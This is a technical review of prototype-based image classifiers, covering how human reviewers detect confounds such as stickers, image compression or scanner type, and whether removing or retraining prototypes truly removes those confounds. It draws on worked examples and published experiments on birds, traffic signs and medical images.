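Khanbayov and colleagues consider the possibility that the doctor is wrong. When a doctor marks a region and names a finding, their software warns if the prototypes for another finding match the region better. It caught 85% of simulated mistakes at a favourable setting, but far fewer when the researchers limited false alarms to a level a clinic might accept. Because the check uses the network's response as the standard, a confounded network could trigger a warning when the doctor is right.

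### More images, finer maps and purer prototypes

The simplest remedy for mixed prototypes is to show people several matches for each one, as ProtoPDebug does. This guards against a judgement that fits only one image. It can also reveal patterns that no single patch shows, such as the link between emergency-room views and some of Nauta and colleagues' hip-fracture prototypes.

More images don't solve the problem when the matches are mixed. If a reviewer sees four tumours and six patches of normal tissue, rejecting the prototype loses the tumours, while keeping it also keeps the normal tissue. Michalski and colleagues' software for splitting prototypes might help, if people can sort the matches.

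Finer maps address the problem of highlighting the wrong pixels, but researchers haven't agreed on which one to use. PRP, one such map, did well in Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests. In Carmichael and colleagues' comparison, it beat the usual map with one backbone and did slightly worse with another. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that it tends to highlight nearby edges, and in one case it highlighted a bird's beak when the prototype showed the back of the head.

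PIXPNet's corrected map avoids such guesses by highlighting everything that could have contributed. When the receptive field covers 70% of the image, however, the map can highlight most of the photograph, which is correct but useless to a reviewer. Smaller receptive fields make the map more specific but lower classification accuracy. On uncropped bird photographs, PIXPNet was 75.3% accurate with an average receptive field of 9.7% and 81.8% accurate with one that covered the whole image.

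A verdict on a prototype would be more informative if the prototype were purer, and PIP-Net's training aims for purity. In Pathak and colleagues' study, PIP-Net had the highest purity for specific kinds of mass and calcification, but it reached only 27% to 38%. Huy and colleagues instead tie each prototype to a named finding during training, so a doctor can judge whether a patch shows fluid in the lung, for example, without having to guess what the prototype represents.

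None of these remedies would expose the JPEG traces, because a compressed head still looks like a head even when reviewers see ten images, a finer map and the right name. Xu-Darme and colleagues point to earlier work that could help. Researchers altered the colour, shape, texture or contrast of an image and measured how much each prototype's similarity score changed. A reviewer could use this test to learn that a head prototype depends mainly on contrast, which they couldn't tell from the picture alone.

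### Which confounds a person can catch

The evidence is strongest for confounds that are visible objects outside the bird or the diseased area, because experiments have tested lay reviewers on these. For confounds that require medical knowledge to recognise, the only evidence is from individual cases.

| Confound | What the reviewer sees | Who can be expected to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, branches, stickers, printed text | Something that isn't part of the subject | Most people, if the map is accurate and the question is clear |
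| Emergency-room view, edge of a hospital bed | Ordinary anatomy or equipment that keeps appearing in one kind of image | Someone who knows how the hospital takes its images and sees many matches together |
| Wrinkled skin, breast density | Real tissue that reveals the patient's age | A specialist, though not reliably |
| Compression, sharpness, exposure, type of scanner | A normal-looking head or lung | Nobody, from the prototype alone |

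Patient position is only sometimes recognisable as a confound. A reviewer can reject a prototype that shows a shoulder in the corner of a chest X-ray, as Bontempelli and colleagues did with arms and elbows. But if the patient's position only changes how the lungs look, the prototype shows a lung, so a developer would have to suspect the confound and test for it by altering the images.

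## Does removing the prototype remove the confound?

A network can keep relying on a confound after a reviewer has correctly marked the confounded prototype and the developer has removed it. The confound can survive through relapse, substitution or a trace in the backbone.

In a relapse, further training moves a prototype back to the confound. This can only happen while the prototypes or the backbone are changing.

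In a substitution, another prototype replaces the removed one and represents the same confound or a different one, such as the sea in the ProtoPDebug experiment. The substitute doesn't have to move in latent space, because refitting can give it a larger last-layer weight.

A trace of the confound in the backbone is harder to notice. A cell's features also depend on the surrounding pixels, so a square next to a wing can raise a wing prototype's score. The prototype's picture would still show only a wing, and any reviewer would approve it.

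The correction methods leave different routes open:

| Correction | Relapse | Substitution | Backbone trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting weights to zero (PIP-Net) | Impossible until someone trains the network again | Impossible, but confounded prototypes that the reviewer missed keep their weights | Stays as strong as before |
| Removing prototypes and adjusting the other weights (Proto-RSet) | Impossible | Possible through larger weights | Can grow with the weights |
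| Retraining with a forgetting loss (ProtoPDebug) | Possible but penalised | Penalised only for confounds that people have forbidden | Stays available if the backbone is frozen |
| Retraining with the original loss (R3) | Possible | Possible | Can grow or shrink |

### A worked example

Suppose a network recognises the Crested Auklet with three prototypes: the blue square, a wing, and another wing that was close to the square in its source photograph. The table gives invented similarity scores for one auklet photograph with and without the square.

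| Prototype | Last-layer weight | Similarity with square | Similarity without square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wing | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wing near square | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

The square's effect on the class score is each prototype's weight times its change in similarity, added up:

effect of the square = Σ weight × (similarity with square − similarity without square)

Here the effect is 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. Setting the square prototype's weight to zero reduces it to 1.5. The square still supplies half of the auklet's score of 3, although the correction looks complete because only the two wing prototypes remain.

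Suppose the developer then refits the remaining weights on training photographs in which every auklet has a square. The auklet's score in those photographs has dropped from 8 to 3, so refitting tends to raise the weights. The last two rows of the table show two ways to raise the score to 5.

| | Weights | Score with square | Score without square | Effect of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
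| Square prototype off | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Off, "wing near square" doubled | 0, 0.5, 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Off, "wing" tripled | 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both refitted networks give the auklet a score of 5 when the square is present, so its score in the training photographs can't distinguish them. But the square's effect is twice as large in the network that doubles the weight of the wing near the square as in the one that triples the weight of the plain wing, so the first network gives an auklet without a square a lower score.

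Refitting is also more likely to produce the network that depends more on the square. Raising the score by 2 requires increasing the weight of the wing near the square by only 0.5, compared with 1 for the plain wing. Many fitting procedures, including Proto-RSet's, add a small penalty for large weights, which favours the smaller increase.

A doubled weight is realistic, since in one example from Donnelly and colleagues, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two were fairly different. If the weight of the prototype for the wing near the square rose to about 2.2, the square would regain its full effect without a square prototype.

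### How a square can affect a wing prototype

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the box that people see. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the strongest 10% of its activation. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps calculated to lower the prototype's score.

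If the box contained everything that mattered, the score would stay the same. In one of their examples it fell by 75%, the same proportion as the drop from 4 to 1 in the worked example.

Sacha and colleagues tested four kinds of prototype network. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most of their measures, and TesNet the least. They suspect that TesNet's way of calculating similarity protects it, because training TesNet without its special losses made little difference.

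These are worst-case results, since an ordinary sticker isn't designed to change a score. They show that pixels outside the box can have a large effect, but not that a particular confound does. Still, training favors features that predict the label, so it could strengthen a link between a wing's features and a square that often appears beside it.

Sacha and colleagues also developed a way to reduce this dependence during training. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's activated area masked. A loss penalises differences between the two activation maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. This made all four networks more stable, ProtoPNet most of all, but the extra pass lengthened training by about 40%.

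The method should weaken traces left by a square beside the wing, but not those left by a confound inside the activated area, such as compression. It requires training, so it can't help someone who only wants to edit a finished network.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) includes a measure of this kind. A large change in a prototype's highest similarity indicates that its picture leaves out part of what the prototype matches. Another measure tracks how a prototype's rank changes when the whole image is altered slightly. That could help with confounds such as sharpness, which no box can isolate.

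### Removing two prototypes for stop signs

Gautam and colleagues ran a ProtoPNet experiment that closely resembles the worked example. They used photographs of five classes of American traffic signs and added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to the bottom of every stop sign in the training data. They then tested the network on stop signs with and without the square.

None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, but two seemed to show part of it. Gautam and colleagues removed each prototype and each pair in turn. Accuracy on signs with squares fell only when they removed at least one of those two, and fell most when they removed both. They then refitted the last layer.

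| Stop signs classified correctly (%) | With square | Without square |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100 | 6.5 |
| Two prototypes removed | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| Last layer refitted | 88.8 | 38.2 |

Removing the prototype stopped the square from helping the network recognise a stop sign, but only until the weights were refitted. Refitting raised accuracy by 67 points on signs with squares and not at all on signs without them. No prototype moved during refitting, so the eight that remained must therefore have already contained information about the square, which the new weights used in place of the removed prototype.

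Removing the two prototypes improved accuracy on signs without squares, which is odd because taking away evidence for a class normally lowers its score. The two prototypes may also have counted towards other classes.

In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues added the square to only half of the stop signs. The network learned to recognise the signs themselves, with 94.6% accuracy when the square was absent. Removing two suspicious prototypes left accuracy on signs with squares at 100%. They take this as further evidence that the usual heatmaps mislead people about which prototypes matter. Their more precise PRP maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some extent.

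The accuracy figure is weak evidence here, though, because a network that recognises almost every stop sign without a square could reach 100% whether or not it used the square. The change in the class score would have been more informative.

A third experiment imitated a deliberate attack. Gautam and colleagues added the square to 15% of the stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. The trained network then recognised only 1% of stop signs with squares. One speed-limit prototype seemed responsible, but removing that prototype raised accuracy to just 6.5%, and refitting lowered it to 2.5%. Accuracy on signs without squares stayed at about 96% throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

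Gautam and colleagues conclude that removing confounded prototypes is not a feasible way to clean up ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues' correction of PIP-Net points the other way, since switching off prototypes removed most of the effect of coloured patches on skin-lesion images. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- Nauta and colleagues used masks of the patches to find 43 prototypes, while Gautam and colleagues removed one or two at a time, which they had picked out from ProtoPNet's imprecise heatmaps.
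- PIP-Net's training tries to make each prototype show one thing, while ProtoPNet's allows mixtures.
- The yellow square was on the stop sign itself, so almost any cell that represented the sign could also have picked up the square.
- Nauta and colleagues didn't refit the weights, and in the first stop-sign experiment it was refitting that brought the confound back.

The evidence suggests that removing prototypes can remove the confound if it is confined to prototypes that people can identify, and if the developer keeps the other weights fixed or refits them on images without the confound. It doesn't show which of these conditions matters most, because no experiment changed them one at a time on the same network.

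Gautam and colleagues propose correcting the data instead. They used PRP maps to automatically sort training images into those with and without the square, so that a developer could discard the images with squares and retrain. The best sorting method was at least 98% accurate in each of three tests. But in their first experiment every stop sign had a square, so discarding those images would have left no stop signs in the training data.

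### Accuracy before and after removal

Proto-RSet's accuracy guarantee can protect a confound, because it limits the loss on training images that contain the confound.

Suppose a network in the worked example needs an auklet score of at least 5 on the training photographs to stay within the limit. The network with the square prototype switched off scores 3, so the limit excludes it. The network with the doubled weight qualifies, even though the square affects it twice as much. The network with the tripled weight also qualifies and would be a better choice, but the limit gives no reason to prefer it.

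A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. When Donnelly and colleagues removed a skin-lesion prototype against the software's warning, test accuracy fell sharply. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so losing a shortcut could lower accuracy as much as losing real medical information.

They could make three replies. First, the limit is adjustable, and they loosened it for the bird experiment. A looser limit allows networks that rely less on the square, but it doesn't favour them, and the network with the lowest training loss is still at the centre of the set.

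They could also say that the software only warns the user, who can override the warning, as they did themselves. This is a good answer to the charge that the guarantee forces people to keep a confound. But a user needs a reason to override the warning, and accuracy on images with the same confound doesn't provide one.

Their strongest reply is that they could remove the skin prototype without losing accuracy once they had added new prototypes. But the 16 new prototypes that stayed in the final network came from the same training images. The unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether some of them represent the lesion better or carry the original confound in a less obvious form.

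The bird experiment seems to avoid this problem because its validation photographs had no squares. But photographs without squares can't show how a network reacts to a square, so the correction may have had an effect even though accuracy barely changed after Proto-RSet removed an average of 81 prototypes. In the worked example, turning off the square prototype reduces the square's effect from 6.5 to 1.5, while the auklet's score without the square stays at 1.5.

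Flat accuracy on these photographs is therefore compatible with a large reduction in reliance on the squares, or with hardly any.

A developer needs two measurements. Accuracy on images without the confound shows how well the network can classify using other evidence, and adding the confound to an image shows whether the network still uses it.

### Removal and retraining in concept bottleneck models

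Enouen and Galhotra provide the most direct comparison of removal with different kinds of retraining. With the prototype network PIP-Net, deleting the prototypes that students rejected helped slightly, but ordinary retraining afterwards reversed some of that gain. Their method, CBDebug, did best.

They also tested a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for a list of concepts and predicts the class from those scores. Its concepts were words or phrases, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". Retraining changed only the last layer. Feedback came from six students or from the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged whether each concept was relevant.

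The table shows worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the task is to distinguish blond from dark hair, and gender is the confound.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, students | MetaShift, students | Waterbirds, GPT | MetaShift, GPT | CelebA, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 |
| Removal only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 |
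| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 |

Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy in all five cases. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that removal harmed this model more than PIP-Net because it used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with PIP-Net's 100 to 200, and had relied on the shortcut instead of relevant concepts. A prototype network with two prototypes per class could have the same problem.

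Ordinary retraining often recovered the loss, but partly by substituting related concepts for the removed ones. In Enouen and Galhotra's Waterbirds example, the original model's main concepts included "lake" and "forest". After removal and retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among the most important. In the MetaShift example, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", and both indicate that the photograph was taken indoors.

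CBDebug tries to prevent this by reweighting and altering the training images. To calculate the weights, it pairs each image's scores for the rejected concepts with the image's class label. It then shuffles the labels in a copy of these pairs, so concepts and labels are no longer related, and trains a small classifier to tell the original pairs from the shuffled ones. If *p* is the estimated probability that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets a weight of p / (1 − p). The lower the weight, the more likely CBDebug is to add rejected concepts to the image.

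A waterbird on water is typical of the original data, so *p* might be 0.375, which gives a weight of 0.6. A waterbird on land is more typical of the shuffled data, and a *p* of 0.88 gives a weight of about 7.

The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, a ratio of 19:1. One user's feedback gave these two groups average weights of 0.6 and 7.1, which reduces the effective ratio to about 1.6:1. For landbirds, the ratio falls from 19:1 to about 7:1. The background becomes much less useful for predicting the class, but is still somewhat informative.

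Reweighting and pasting both seem to matter for PIP-Net. On Waterbirds, reweighting alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.2%, pasting alone gave 75.5%, and the two together gave 79.4%. Learning from Failure, an existing method that reweights images without human feedback, reached 75.4%. Deleting the prototypes that students had rejected gave 74.4%, so without CBDebug's retraining, using the feedback worked no better than Learning from Failure.

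Even after large gains, the text-based model's worst-group accuracy was just over 50%, about what guessing would achieve, since Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes. CBDebug stopped the model from getting the hardest group systematically wrong, but didn't make it reliable on that group. The results with students on Waterbirds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7% while worst-group accuracy rose by more than 40 points. A developer who required unchanged average accuracy would have rejected this correction.

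Enouen and Galhotra also tested on ISIC skin images with seven confounds, including rulers, hair and ink markings. The AUROC, where 50% is chance, was 39.3% originally, 41.7% after removal, 37.7% after ordinary retraining and 58.0% after CBDebug.

The PIP-Net results apply directly to prototype networks, although the differences are small. The text-based results are good evidence for the risk of substitution through the weights, which could also happen in Proto-RSet because it too keeps the backbone fixed and adjusts only the last layer. But the text-based experiments don't provide evidence about relapse, because a concept defined by a word can't drift towards a different part of the image. The CelebA and ISIC results are less directly relevant to human feedback on prototypes, because a language model gave all the feedback and the experiments didn't use a prototype network.

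### Counterexamples judged by a teacher

Another approach corrects the network without removing anything. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the two versions and decides whether the relevant feature has changed.

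For example, the generator may change the classifier's answer from "not blond" to "blond" by adding make-up and leaving the hair dark. The teacher rejects the change, and the altered photograph goes into the training data with its original label, "not blond". Retraining on such counterexamples teaches the classifier that make-up doesn't determine hair colour. The teacher doesn't need to know about the confound in advance, because the generator's changes reveal it.

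The researchers tested their method, CFKD, on five datasets. The first task was to judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the confound. The other tasks were to recognize smiles, confounded by a copyright tag; blond hair, confounded by gender; cancer cells, confounded by the hospital that supplied the slide; and the developmental stage of ovarian follicles in rats, confounded by the follicles' size. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and confound.

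| Average group accuracy (%) | Squares | Smiles | Blond hair | Cancer | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Extra generated images, no teacher | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Confound removed from the features (P-ClArC) | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Of these methods, P-ClArC is the most similar to deleting a confounded prototype, although it acts on the features of an ordinary classifier. It improved all five results, so removal can help even without counterexamples, but CFKD improved them more. RR-ClArC, which also acts on the network's features, did slightly better than CFKD on the cancer slides, with 81.3%.

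Bender and colleagues also checked whether the teacher's judgement mattered. On the squares, they compared feedback from a person, a program with masks of the relevant area, and a second network (the "oracle") trained on data without the confound. All three improved the classifier. A fourth teacher, which accepted or rejected images at random, reduced the classifier to chance performance.

The random teacher is a useful control, but it doesn't isolate the value of good feedback, because wrong labels damage a classifier. In another test, adding extra generated images without any teacher helped much less. Together, these tests make it unlikely that additional data explains the improvement. However, most of the results in the table depend on the oracle, and a person would probably make more mistakes.

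Work on prototype networks would benefit from a similar control, in which a developer deletes the same number of prototypes at random and compares the effect on images with and without the confound. Donnelly and colleagues did remove random prototypes, but only to check that accuracy stayed stable.

CFKD's classifiers had no prototypes and its teachers judged pairs of images, so its results don't show that prototype feedback works. But CFKD still worked when the confound and the label went together in every training image, a case where reweighting can't help because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. CFKD also reduced reliance on follicle size. A prototype might not reveal that confound, since a picture of a large follicle would look relevant.

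Bender and colleagues also choose the final classifier by how often the teacher accepts the generator's changes as relevant, rather than by accuracy on held-out images, because those images may contain the same confound. This measure depends on the quality of the generator and the teacher, but it doesn't reward a classifier for exploiting the confound.

### Inserting and deleting the confound

The most direct way to find out whether a correction worked is to change the confound in held-out images and measure how the class score responds. For a coloured square, the test could go as follows:

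1. Paste the square into images that lack it, including images of other classes, and erase it from images that have it.
2. Make control edits of the same size and shape, such as a plain patch in the same place.
3. Measure the change in the class score for each edit, in both the original and the corrected network.
4. Multiply each prototype's change in similarity by its last-layer weight to see where the change in the score comes from.

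The results distinguish the ways in which a confound can survive:

| Result in the corrected network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The square has no more effect than the control, and accuracy without it is high | The network no longer uses the square and has other evidence |
| The square has no more effect than the control, but accuracy without it is low | The network no longer uses the square but has little to replace it |
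| Most of the effect comes from a prototype that shows the square | Relapse, substitution, or a prototype that the reviewer missed |
| The effect comes from prototypes that show only the bird | A trace in the backbone |

Comparing the prototypes before and after retraining can distinguish a relapse from a prototype that was already there. In the worked example, the remaining effect of 1.5 comes entirely from the wing near the square, which suggests a trace.

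Measuring the score matters because it can change while accuracy stays the same. If a square raises a class's score from 5 to 8 when 5 was already the highest score, accuracy is unaffected, but the same square could change the predicted class for a less typical bird.

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) also recommends deletion and addition tests for prototype networks, mainly to check whether a prototype's picture is accurate. It advises deleting every region that matches the prototype well, because a car-tyre prototype will still find a match if only one of four tyres is deleted. It warns that edited images may look unlike anything in the training data, and that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. The control edits therefore need the same shape. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they compared swapped X-ray markers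 with randomly chosen patches.

The same test could help with the disputed skin prototype. If the prototype matches something outside the lesion, such as a ruler or a dark corner, a developer could erase that feature from the test images and paste it into images of other lesions. If the predictions followed the pasted feature, the drop in accuracy after removing the prototype would mostly come from losing a shortcut. If the prototype matches part of the lesion, the test can still measure how much the network relies on that part, but a dermatologist would have to decide whether the network should rely on it.

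Some confounds are much harder to edit than a square. A developer can recompress an image, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, but can't easily change a patient's age or the density of a breast without altering the rest of the image. Generators like the one in CFKD may make such edits possible. The developer would still need to check that the generator had changed only the confound, because an edit that also altered the tumour would make a network that ignores the confound appear to rely on it.
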